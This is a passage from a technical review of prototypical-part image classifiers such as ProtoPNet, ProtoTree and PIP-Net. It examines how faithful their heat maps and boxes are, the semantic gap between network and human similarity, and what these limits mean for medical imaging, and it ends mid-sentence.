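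The original ProtoPNet can also do better than it did in 2019 if its backbone is suitably trained. When Moffett and colleagues retrained it with its original distance, it scored 69.2% with both VGG-19 and DenseNet-161, but 84.5% with a ResNet-50 first trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. With the angle-based measure, scores ranged from 73.4% to 87.0%. The choice of backbone and its earlier training changed the score by up to 15 points, far more than the gap between ProtoPNets and plain networks in 2019.

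Results on cars are harder to compare across years. Moffett and colleagues found that the original Stanford Cars files were no longer available, so they used a public copy with known labelling errors.

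## What the boxes and heat maps show

ProtoPNet draws its heat maps and boxes in a separate step that converts positions in the 7 by 7 grid into positions in the photograph. Clinicians depend on this step to check whether a match makes sense, because the scores alone do not show where to look.

### From 49 scores to a picture

For each prototype, the program enlarges the activation map of 49 similarity scores to the size of the photograph, interpolating smoothly between the scores. The enlarged map, coloured and laid over the photograph, is the heat map. The box is the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the map's 95th percentile, the value that separates the top 5% of pixels from the rest. Chen and colleagues show the prototype itself in the same way, using the training image it came from.

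A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but only 49 scores, one for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. The heat map's smooth colours are interpolated from these scores and add no information. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the interpolation can lead non-experts to believe that the network estimated a value for every pixel.

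The percentile rule also fixes the highlighted area at five per cent of the pixels, or about 2,500, so no box can be smaller than a square of about 50 by 50 pixels, even if the prototype responds to an eye 10 pixels wide. A poor match also gets a box, because the cut-off depends only on the values in the same map. If two distant cells have nearly equal scores, the box may have to contain both and can then cover most of the image, although the network used only the higher score.

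Many later networks use the same drawing method. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) lists ProtoPool and PIP-Net, two successors of ProtoPNet, among the networks that enlarge the activation map. It also notes that the method assumes the backbone preserves spatial information.

### How much of the image one cell can reflect

The receptive field of a latent patch is the part of the image that can influence its numbers. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, each cell depends on a square 3 pixels wide. After two layers the square is 5 pixels wide, because each filter combines neighbouring cells whose squares overlap. Backbones also shrink the grid several times, usually by half, and each halving doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. After four halvings, a single 3 by 3 layer widens the receptive field by 32 pixels.

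For VGG-19, one of the backbones Chen and colleagues used, this arithmetic gives a receptive field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. The receptive fields of cells near an edge still don't reach the far side, so the average latent patch depends on about 70% of the image. Carmichael and colleagues found that this was the lowest figure among the backbones in the original paper. For most backbones in earlier work on these networks, the figure was 100%, so any pixel could affect any score.

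The centre of the receptive field need not lie under the cell either. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network. Each filter copies the value diagonally up and to the left of its position, and the second layer also shrinks the grid. If the only bright pixel of a 3 by 3 image is in the top left corner, the only active cell of the 2 by 2 output is in the bottom right, so ProtoPNet's drawing method would highlight the wrong corner. The example shows that the design does not guarantee a correct location, but because the filters are artificial, it does not show how often trained networks shift locations this way.

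### Tests of the highlighted pixels

If a heat map identifies the pixels behind a score, blacking them out should lower that score. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues applied this test to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the tree-shaped network mentioned earlier, in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They blacked out up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest, and recorded how much of the original similarity score remained. They compared the enlarged activation map with a random map and with two saliency methods, SmoothGrads and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). SmoothGrads averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image. PRP divides the score among the cells of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

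The table gives the average share of the score that remained on test images, with a ResNet-50 backbone. Lower values mean the map highlighted pixels that mattered more.

| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, full bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

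The usual map was much better than chance on cropped birds but only slightly better on the other two sets. Cropping probably helps because a bird that fills more of the picture is harder to miss. The car result comes from a weak network, with an accuracy of only 71.4% according to a longer version of the study, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023).

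A misplaced visualization can make a sound network look biased. With the usual method, 52% of the ProtoTree patches from test images seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the patch overlapped the bird. With PRP, only 0.5% did. For ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, the share fell only from 23% to 17%, so some of those prototypes probably did respond to background. Visualizations can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work by Gautam and colleagues, who developed PRP, in which imprecise visualizations hid a network's reliance on irrelevant marks such as watermarks.

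*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, by Sacha and colleagues, changes only the pixels outside the box. For each test image, a program adjusted those pixels in 40 small steps to lower the score of the best-matching prototype. If the score depended only on the box, these changes would not affect it. In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone, the score fell by 24% on average, and accuracy on birds dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. On cars, the score fell by 28% and accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 78.1%.

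These boxes enclosed the top 10% of pixels, so they were larger than usual. However, the program searched for the most damaging changes, and such searches can mislead ordinary networks too. The result shows that pixels outside the box can change the score, but it overstates how much they would affect the score across everyday variation between photographs.

The newest networks may be more exposed to this problem. Many replace the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to share information among all of them in each layer. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested several such networks by encoding each region highlighted in an explanation without the rest of the image. The accuracy of a transformer version of ProtoPNet on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6%. Part of this drop could come from the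 unfamiliar input, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions raised accuracy only to 54.3%.

They also covered each explained region with the image's average colour, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The transformer ProtoPNet still assigned the regions 84% of their original evidence. The contribution it assigned to a region was only weakly related to the effect of removing that region, with a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

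### Are the explanations faithful by construction?

Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations, unlike those of post-hoc methods, are "actually used during classification". This is true of the scoring sheet, whose points add up to the logits, and of the grid position of each best match.

Wolf and colleagues object that a user cannot divide a prediction proportionally among the distances, because the logarithm in the similarity formula makes the logits a nonlinear function of them. But the scoring sheet lists the scores after the logarithm, and those do add up. The objection does not affect the sheet as long as readers treat the scores, not the distances, as the evidence.

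The step from score to pixels is not guaranteed to be faithful. The network never uses the enlarged map or the box to reach its answer. Both are guesses about which pixels produced one cell's numbers, and they ignore the backbone's filters. In this respect the box is a post-hoc explanation, even though the network has built-in explanations. A user who hears that the whole display is faithful by design may trust the box as much as the arithmetic, which is the only part with that guarantee.

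Chen and colleagues defend the box by arguing that the activation map keeps the spatial layout of the backbone's output, so its peak should mark the part that the prototype represents. The best evidence for their view suggests that a cell's numbers depend mostly on a small part of its receptive field. When Xu-Darme and colleagues used PRP to choose which pixels to black out, removing less than 2% of the image cut the average prototype's score by more than 80% with ResNet-50. With VGG-19, they had to remove about 7% for the same drop.

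That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from the training images that supplied the prototypes. On those images the distance is zero and the score is at its maximum of about 9.21. A squared distance of 0.01 would halve the score, so almost any disturbance of the right area lowers it sharply. Wolf and colleagues, using their own method, also reached the opposite conclusion, that prototypes drew on most of the image. Even if the important area is small, the box still has to be in the right place, and in the deletion test PRP located that area more reliably than the enlarged map did.

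### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is to replace the enlarged map with SmoothGrads or PRP. Neither requires retraining, so accuracy stays the same. PRP takes about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrads with ten noisy copies of the image, and it needs rules written for the particular backbone. Both are saliency methods, so developers who chose the network to avoid post-hoc explanations end up using one for part of it. The user still gets the matching training patch and the exact scores, which an ordinary saliency map does not provide.

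Wolf and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players. Here the players are pixels, and the total is the change in a prototype's distance between a blank image and the full one. Let f(S) be the distance when only the pixels in the set S are visible. With n pixels, the value of pixel i is

ψ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (f(S with i) − f(S)),

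where |S| is the number of pixels in S. This is the average change that the pixel makes when pixels appear in random order. Suppose an image has two pixels, and f is 0 with neither visible, 1 with only A, 2 with only B and 5 with both. Pixel A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. Pixel B adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The values add up to 5, the full change, whereas the colours of an enlarged activation map have no such total.

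Calculating Shapley values exactly for a real image would take far too many evaluations, so Wolf and colleagues approximate them. In all their experiments, removing pixels in the order given by the Shapley values changed the distance more than 1,000 times as much as removing them in the order given by ProtoPNet's map. The Shapley maps are harder to read, however, because they spread over much of the image, including the background, and no longer yield a patch to crop out. The method also requires developers to remove the logarithm from the network.

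Training can instead push the network to depend on the area the box will show. Sacha and colleagues pass each training image through the network twice, once in full and once with everything outside the highlighted area hidden, and penalise differences between the two activation maps. They also hide random rectangles in the training images. With both measures, changes outside the box lowered ProtoPNet's score by 1.7% on average, compared with 24% without them. Accuracy on unaltered bird images was almost unchanged at 76.5%, but training took about 40% longer. The same settings lowered ProtoTree's accuracy by 10 points, although a weaker penalty avoided the loss. Hiding rectangles without the penalty added little training time, raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6% and still reduced the fall in the score to 5%.

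Carmichael and colleagues change the architecture so that their network, PixPNet, takes its latent patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. It then computes each patch's exact receptive field and highlights that region. Where receptive fields overlap, each pixel takes the highest of their scores. The table shows the trade-off on full bird photographs, with the average receptive field given as a share of the image.

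| Backbone | Earlier layer: receptive field | Accuracy | Later layer: receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

For a given backbone, using smaller regions lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Even the lowest accuracy is close to the 75.7% reached by the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained on full photographs. The comparison slightly favours the older network, because its published code used test accuracy to guide training, while Carmichael and colleagues kept a separate validation set.

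The test of the new maps started from a random image and restored the real pixels in the order that each map ranked them. With VGG-16 and the earlier layer, recovering the original similarity score took 7% of the pixels with the new map and 36% with the usual enlarged map. The most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, had a receptive field that covered the whole image, so its highlighted region is correct but does not locate anything.

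For vision transformers, Tomczyk and colleagues divide the object into six parts and encode each independently. The network also scores pairs of parts, and its explanation attributes those scores to the pair. Accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft was between 0.7 and 3.2 points lower than with the same network using unrestricted self-attention. The method also needs an extra stage to separate the object from its background and find corresponding parts in every image. *ProtoMask* (2025) also divides up the image first. It limits each picture to one object part, such as the head. This reduces the damage from an inaccurate saliency map but makes the result depend on how well the part was outlined.

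### Reading a scan for a small lesion

Suppose a chest X-ray covers 35 by 35 cm and the developers shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid then covers 5 by 5 cm. A round nodule 1 cm across takes up about 3% of one cell, while the smallest possible box is nearly 8 cm wide and has 78 times the nodule's area. Even with a perfectly placed box, the radiologist would still have to search a large region of lung containing ribs and blood vessels.

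A box that doesn't mark what the network responded to could cause two kinds of error. If the network responded to a real nodule but the box lies over healthy lung, the radiologist may find nothing in the box and dismiss a correct warning. If the box happens to contain a nodule but the score came from a chest tube or a printed label, the radiologist may conclude that the network found the disease. The second error is harder to notice because the box is where the radiologist would expect it to be. It would also mislead developers who use the boxes to look for shortcuts before release.

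The limited evidence from medical images points the same way. In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues report that prototypical-part networks have difficulty capturing the relevant region in medical applications. Wolf and colleagues trained networks to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs on chest X-rays. In the network they illustrate, almost all of ProtoPNet's pictures of its prototypes fell in the background. The Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs, but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine, and they looked similar for most prototypes. That network averaged only 72.6% on the test images, with both classes weighted equally, so weak training may explain some of the result. Pneumonia also tends to affect a larger area than a nodule, which should make it easier to locate.

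Cropping the scan around a suspicious area, as developers often do for mammograms, makes the lesion larger relative to the grid and reduces how far the box can be from it. Some networks for breast masses also use prototypes of several sizes. Neither measure ensures that the score came from the boxed pixels, but developers can check this on scans with known lesions by covering the lesion to see whether the score falls, then covering the rest of the scan instead to see whether the score stays about the same. If covering the boxed area barely changes the score, they should not show the box to clinicians as the reason for the prediction.

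## What the network counts as similar

Even a correctly placed box shows only which part of an image matched a prototype, not which property of that part produced the score. For example, Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype showing the head of a white pelican. A match could depend on the white neck, the beak's orange color or the beak's shape, and the single score doesn't separate them. On a mammogram, a prototype of a spiculated mass might match because of the spikes, the brightness of the tissue or the grain of the image, and only the spikes would give a radiologist a good reason to agree.

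Training adjusts the feature vectors to separate the classes, but no term in ProtoPNet's loss function requires patches with similar vectors to look alike to people. Researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a network scores as similar and what people see as similar.

In ordinary use, the network can match image parts that people would not consider similar. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) trained a ProtoPNet that classified 97% of everyday test images correctly. One of its snowmobile prototypes showed the skis, but its closest matches in test images included wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. Imprecise heat maps may explain part of this mismatch.

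It is also hard to predict which properties a network will use. People rely heavily on shape when they judge similarity, but Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2019 that networks trained on everyday photographs rely mostly on texture. They showed networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and recorded which object each network named. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this conclusion because the texture in these images also carried colours and pieces of outline, and its signal was stronger because it covered the whole picture. Developers therefore have to test their own network to find out what its matches depend on.

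### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that "this looks like that" explains a decision only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They tested both directions of this condition on bird photographs, using ProtoPNets with three backbones.

To find patches that match without looking alike, researchers started with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then used a program to change the pixels in 40 small steps, raising the prototype's score at another place and lowering it at the original one. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had given the real head. The predicted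 species was still correct, so a user who checked only the prediction would have missed the mismatch.

The researchers tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each one, they tried to move the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with ResNet-34.

Adversarial training partly remedies this. Developers add harmful noise to the training images so that the network learns to resist it. This cut the attacks' success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, and few hospitals would accept a loss of about 20 percentage points.

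When the researchers designed noise of the same strength to disrupt the classification instead, the accuracy of both ordinarily trained networks fell to 0%. Prototypes therefore don't protect a network from such noise, but the experiment didn't measure how often matches go wrong on unaltered images.

### When the match depends on compression

The other experiment used JPEG compression instead of designed noise. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and it leaves faint traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed their photographs heavily (to 20% quality), and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. They then compared the scores for test photographs of these species with and without compression.

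When the compression was removed, the scores of the best-matching prototypes fell sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same. The scores also changed unevenly, so different prototypes often ranked highest. The explanations still showed a part of one bird next to a part of another, with no indication that compression mattered.

The table shows the effect on accuracy. The last column shows the results of a remedy that gave every training photograph, whatever its species, a 50% chance of being compressed.

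| Backbone | Ordinary training, original photographs | Half the species compressed, tested with the same compression | Half the species compressed, tested on originals | Random compression in training, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The networks had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. If their accuracy stayed at about 80% on the species whose photographs were left uncompressed, they must have correctly classified only about 9% to 18% of the other species' original photographs.

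On similarly compressed photographs, accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than with ordinary training, presumably because the traces of compression narrowed the choice to half of the species. A developer who tested only on such photographs could easily have mistaken this for an improvement.

Random compression reduced accuracy much less than adversarial training did, by at most 2 points on original photographs. It also made the scores far more stable, although some erratic changes remained. But it works only if the developers know which trace to randomise.

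### Hidden marks in medical images

Hoffmann and colleagues consider the semantic gap more serious in medicine than in identifying birds. Anyone can see that a bird's stomach is not its head, but people are naturally less good at judging medical images, so a flawed explanation is harder to spot. The researchers suspect that their results also apply to noise in MRI scans and to speckle, the grainy pattern in ultrasound images, but they tested neither. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and describe their paper as a call for caution.

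Medical datasets are often built in a way that resembles the JPEG experiment. If a cancer centre supplies most of the malignant scans and a screening clinic most of the benign ones, and the two use different scanners or store their files differently, the images in each class will carry faint traces of their source. A prototype could then match a scan partly because of the scanner, while the clinician sees two masses side by side. This is an inference, since the JPEG experiment used bird images and no medical ones.

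There is more direct evidence that networks learn visible marks, such as the word "portable" on chest X-rays. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show further examples from skin and bone images, and note that networks designed to be interpretable learn such marks too. People can notice and object to a mark that is visible in the prototype's picture, but not to a trace like that of JPEG compression.

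Developers can check for such traces before release by processing the same scans in several ways, such as with different compression or simulated scanner noise, and comparing the similarity scores. The anatomy is the same in every version, so if the scores change, the matches depend partly on the processing.

### Birds explained with parts of cars

Baniecki and Biecek also tested whether a network needs meaningful prototypes to be accurate. They trained ProtoViT, a prototypical-part network built on a vision transformer, to recognise birds, then replaced its bird prototypes with the encodings of parts of cars. Accuracy on birds fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three backbones, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest.

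The resulting explanations were absurd, but some had a superficial logic. The network matched black wings to black car doors and a bird's eye to a headlight. Baniecki and Biecek warn that, because of confirmation bias, readers who expect a resemblance tend to find one, and that this also happens when the prototypes do show birds.

Researchers had to manipulate this network deliberately, because normal projection would never give a bird network prototypes of cars. The experiment shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that prototypes are meaningful, though it doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless. The last layer can apparently learn to sort birds by similarity to almost any varied set of reference points.

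When the prototypes were replaced with ones from bird species outside the dataset, accuracy with the best backbone was 85.6%. Few people would notice an unfamiliar bird in a small patch, and a clinician using a medical network might similarly overlook a prototype from the wrong kind of scan.

Baniecki and Biecek trained networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays to change their answer when a small mark appeared in a corner of the image. The explanation stayed close to the original one, so a normal-looking explanation does not rule out tampering. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in a network that draws its prototypes with a decoder. A prototype could look like the digit 0 while the network internally treated it more like a 1.

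### How lay people judge the matches

The largest of these tests with people is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heat maps, GradCAM (a post-hoc saliency method) and BagNet (a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image). Most of the tests used bird photographs, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

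In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched region. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

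| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. This was still the lowest rate of the four methods, and ProtoPNet also had the widest gap between how often participants accepted correct and wrong predictions, so the prototypes did carry some useful information. On the four-way task, however, GradCAM's heat maps helped people more than ProtoPNet's matches did.

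Kim and colleagues interpret the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias. Their study can't show how much the explanations contributed to this acceptance, because no group judged the predictions without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, since the species names were hidden. Participants may also have assumed from the start that a computer is usually right.

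Kim and colleagues intended the similarity ratings to measure the semantic gap directly. For ProtoTree, the participants' ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks (negative values indicate agreement). Neither was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap. But the p-values they report (0.49 and 0.12) correspond to only about ten data points per task. With so few, even moderate agreement such as −0.52 could easily miss significance, so the evidence of a gap is much stronger for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

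*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of Kim and colleagues' study, arguing that people give unreliable answers when rating vague qualities on a fine scale. The study also hid the similarity scores and showed the prototypes sorted by class, whereas many of these networks weigh all their prototypes together. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanation in this way because their pilot studies suggested that lay people would struggle with the full scoring sheet. They also acknowledge that the groups were small and that experts using a real application might respond differently.

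Despite these results, participants valued explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Describing a match in words

Several groups have tried to show what a match depends on. Nauta and colleagues do this without changing the network. Their program makes five altered copies of an image. It shifts the hue in one, and reduces the saturation in another and the contrast in a third. For the other two, it warps the image along a wave to distort shapes, and applies a noise filter to smooth away fine texture. The importance of a property is the drop in the similarity score at the same location:

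importance = score of the original − score of the altered copy.

Suppose a patch scores 4.0 against a prototype. Changing the hue lowers the score to 1.5, and smoothing the texture lowers it to 3.8. The importance of each feature is the drop in score, 2.5 for hue and 0.2 for texture, so the match depends mainly on colour.

To describe a prototype in general, the program averages the importance over all training images, weighting each image by its original score. If a second image in the example scores only 1.0, with a hue importance of 0.1, the weighted average is (4.0 × 2.5 + 1.0 × 0.1) / 5.0 = 2.02. A plain average would be 1.3, because it gives the second image equal weight even though the prototype hardly appears in it.

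The method corrected some natural misreadings of prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on birds. A prototype showing red webbed feet depended on their colour and hardly at all on their shape. Another, which seemed to show a red eye, responded mostly to the dark and light stripes around the eye. Four pelican prototypes that looked almost the same to people depended on different properties.

There are no correct values to compare these importances with, so Nauta and colleagues checked whether training and test images gave similar values. They report no significant difference, but their p-values are extremely small, which in the test they name would normally indicate a difference. The check therefore doesn't establish that the values are stable. The properties also overlap, since smoothing the texture can blur an outline.

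The program also doesn't show which hue matters, only that hue does. It can measure only the properties its developers thought of, so the original five properties would not have identified JPEG compression as the cause of a match. Developers can add other alterations, so the method is convenient for testing a medical network for a suspected scanner effect. For grey images such as X-rays, they would drop hue and saturation.

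### Showing several examples of each prototype

If a prototype comes with several training patches, people can look for what the patches have in common. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this called ProtoConcepts. Each prototype is a ball in the space of feature vectors instead of a single point. Every latent patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any training patch in it is an equally valid picture of the prototype, and projection is unnecessary.

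If the balls are too small, many contain no training patches, and the developers have to remove them. In one network that started with 202 prototypes, a slightly smaller starting radius left only 61 and lowered accuracy from about 85% to 81.5%. If the balls are too large, the patches inside each one have little in common. With a suitable radius, accuracy was about the same as with single prototypes. A ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone scored 77.9% on bird images with ProtoConcepts and 78.0% without.

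Ma and colleagues showed online participants only a network's explanations and asked which of two species it had predicted. Participants who saw one patch per prototype, as in ProtoPNet, were right 51.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw several patches per prototype were right 62.1% of the time.

The reader still has to work out what the patches have in common, which may be several things. If all the examples of a prototype came from one hospital, they would all share a trace of its scanner that the reader couldn't see. But pictures can show patterns that have no name. Ma and colleagues mention types of breast tissue in mammograms for which radiologists have no established term, so it might not be possible to describe them in words.

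### Separating colour from shape

In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) split the network into two branches. One receives only a grey version of the image, so it relies on shape and texture. The other receives a version shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, so it can use colour but not patterns. Each branch gives every location a score between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the two scores. A bird's head with the right shape but the wrong colour might get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the user sees both scores. Each species' prototypes also follow the same order of body parts, which makes species easier to compare.

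To test how much the networks relied on colour, the researchers changed the hues in the bird photographs while preserving their brightness. The accuracy of PIP-Net, an earlier prototypical-part network, fell from 83.9% to 53.0%. LucidPPN fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, and its grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. PIP-Net's ordinary explanations did not show how heavily it depended on colour.

The separation had a mixed effect on accuracy. LucidPPN scored 2.8 points lower than PIP-Net on birds and 1.4 points lower on dogs, but more than 3 points higher on both cars and flowers. In a study with 30 online participants per method, participants identified the network's choice between two species 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.044) in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. It would not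 have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues consider the semantic gap unresolved, partly because LucidPPN does not separate shape from texture. This matters especially in radiology. The method might help with colour photographs of skin or stained tissue samples, but X-rays, mammograms and most ultrasound images are grey, so the colour branch would add almost nothing. The other branch still could not show whether a breast mass matched because of its outline or the texture of the tissue inside it.

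## Later designs that change the number, sharing and weighting of prototypes

With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet computes 2,000 similarity scores per photograph. That is too many for a person to check, and many of them are redundant. Elhadri and colleagues attribute much of the redundancy to parts that distinguish groups of classes rather than single classes. For example, prothonotary warblers and Wilson's warblers both have yellow feathers. ProtoPNet can't assign one yellow prototype to both species, and its separation term can push their two yellow prototypes apart.

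Training with fewer prototypes from the start lowers accuracy. In *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020), a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone reached 72.6% accuracy on birds with two prototypes per species, compared with about 79% with the usual ten.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPShare starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes. It treats two prototypes p and q as similar if they give nearly the same scores to the training images, even if their vectors are far apart:

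similarity = 1 / (sum over training images of (score of p − score of q)²).

Suppose prototypes p and q score 4.0 and 3.8 on one image, 0.5 and 0.6 on a second, and 3.0 and 3.1 on a third. The squared differences add up to 0.06, so the similarity is about 17. A prototype that scored 0.4, 4.1 and 0.2 on the same images would have a similarity to p of only 0.03.

The program deletes one prototype of each similar pair, also assigns the other to the deleted prototype's class, and adds their weights together. It then readjusts the last layer and repeats the process. In one case it merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species, all showing a belly brighter than the wings. With ResNet-34, merging cut the number of prototypes from 2,000 to 400 and gave an accuracy of 74.7%. That is better than training with 400 from the start, but 4 to 5 points below the full ProtoPNet.

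ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, learns during training which species share which prototypes. All species draw on one pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has ten slots, and each slot assigns a probability to every prototype in the pool. Training gradually sharpens these probabilities until nearly all of each slot's probability is on one prototype. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species. On average, about ten species use each prototype.

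ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to the maximum of the activation map minus its average. This lowers the score of a prototype that matches everywhere, such as one for blue sky. In medical images, it could also reduce the evidence for a disease when the disease covers more of the scan. In the earlier example of a 49-cell grid, a scan with one close match to a nodule prototype would score 4.29, while a scan with ten would score 3.49.

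With ResNet-34, ProtoPool scored 80.3% on birds, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet that had 1,655 prototypes left after pruning. Sharing prototypes therefore did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. ProtoPool's best single network reached 85.5%, but it used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Most of that gain probably came from the backbone, because the original ProtoPNet reached 84.5% with a similar one.

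### A tree of yes-or-no matches

Even with 202 prototypes, a full explanation is long. ProtoTree, the network in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, shortens it by placing one prototype at each fork of a tree. If the closest latent patch is at distance d from the prototype, the image goes right with probability exp(−d) and left otherwise. The chance of going right is 90% at a distance of 0.1 and 14% at a distance of 2. Each endpoint, or leaf, holds a learned set of class probabilities. The prediction is the average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf.

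A tree of height nine starts with 511 prototypes. Pruning removes the leaves that give nearly equal probabilities to every species, which reduces the number of prototypes to about 202. After training, developers can follow only the most probable path. This barely changed accuracy on birds (82.19% instead of 82.20%) and reduced the explanation to about eight matches, with a maximum of nine.

The main drawback of a prototype tree is that every left turn treats the absence of a match as evidence. A tree could classify a bird as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, although many other species lack them too. Some forks also rely on the background. One tree used a green leaf to separate grey catbirds from black terns, since the terns in the training photographs were usually near sky or water. When the tree follows a single path, one wrong turn can also decide the answer,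 whereas in a weighted sum the other prototypes can outweigh a bad match.

### PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues designed *PIP-Net*, which several groups have since applied to medical images, including X-rays of fractures. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the semantic gap comes mainly from training that assumes all images of a class share the same parts. If each picture in a class showed either a sun or a dog, ProtoPNet could learn one prototype for both, because its cluster term rewards closeness to patches of the class whether or not they look alike. A medical class such as "abnormal" could cause the same problem.

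PIP-Net stores no separate prototype vectors and measures no distances. Each number in a latent patch belongs to one prototype, so a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, whose patches have 768 numbers, can have up to 768 prototypes. At each location, softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The prototypes therefore compete, since a large share for one leaves little for the others. The network then takes each prototype's largest share anywhere in the image as its presence score, which lies between 0 and 1. The score of class k is

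score_k = p_1 × w_1k + p_2 × w_2k + … + p_D × w_Dk,

where p_d is the presence score of prototype d, w_dk is its weight for class k, and D is the number of prototypes. No weight can be negative, and training drives most of them to 0. There is no projection step. Users see the training patches where a prototype has its highest shares, but no single patch defines it.

Training begins without class labels. The program makes two altered versions of each image, for example with different colours, and compares the shares z′ and z″ of the same patch in both. The alignment loss is

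L_A = −(average over locations of log(z′ · z″)),

where the dot means multiplying the matching shares and adding the products. If both versions give one prototype the whole patch, the loss is 0. If both split the patch equally between two prototypes, the loss is 0.69 even though the versions agree. The loss therefore favours patches that clearly belong to one prototype. The choice of alterations determines which differences the network learns to ignore, so developers of a medical version must avoid any that change the diagnosis.

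A network could reduce this loss to 0 by assigning every patch to the same prototype. A second term prevents this:

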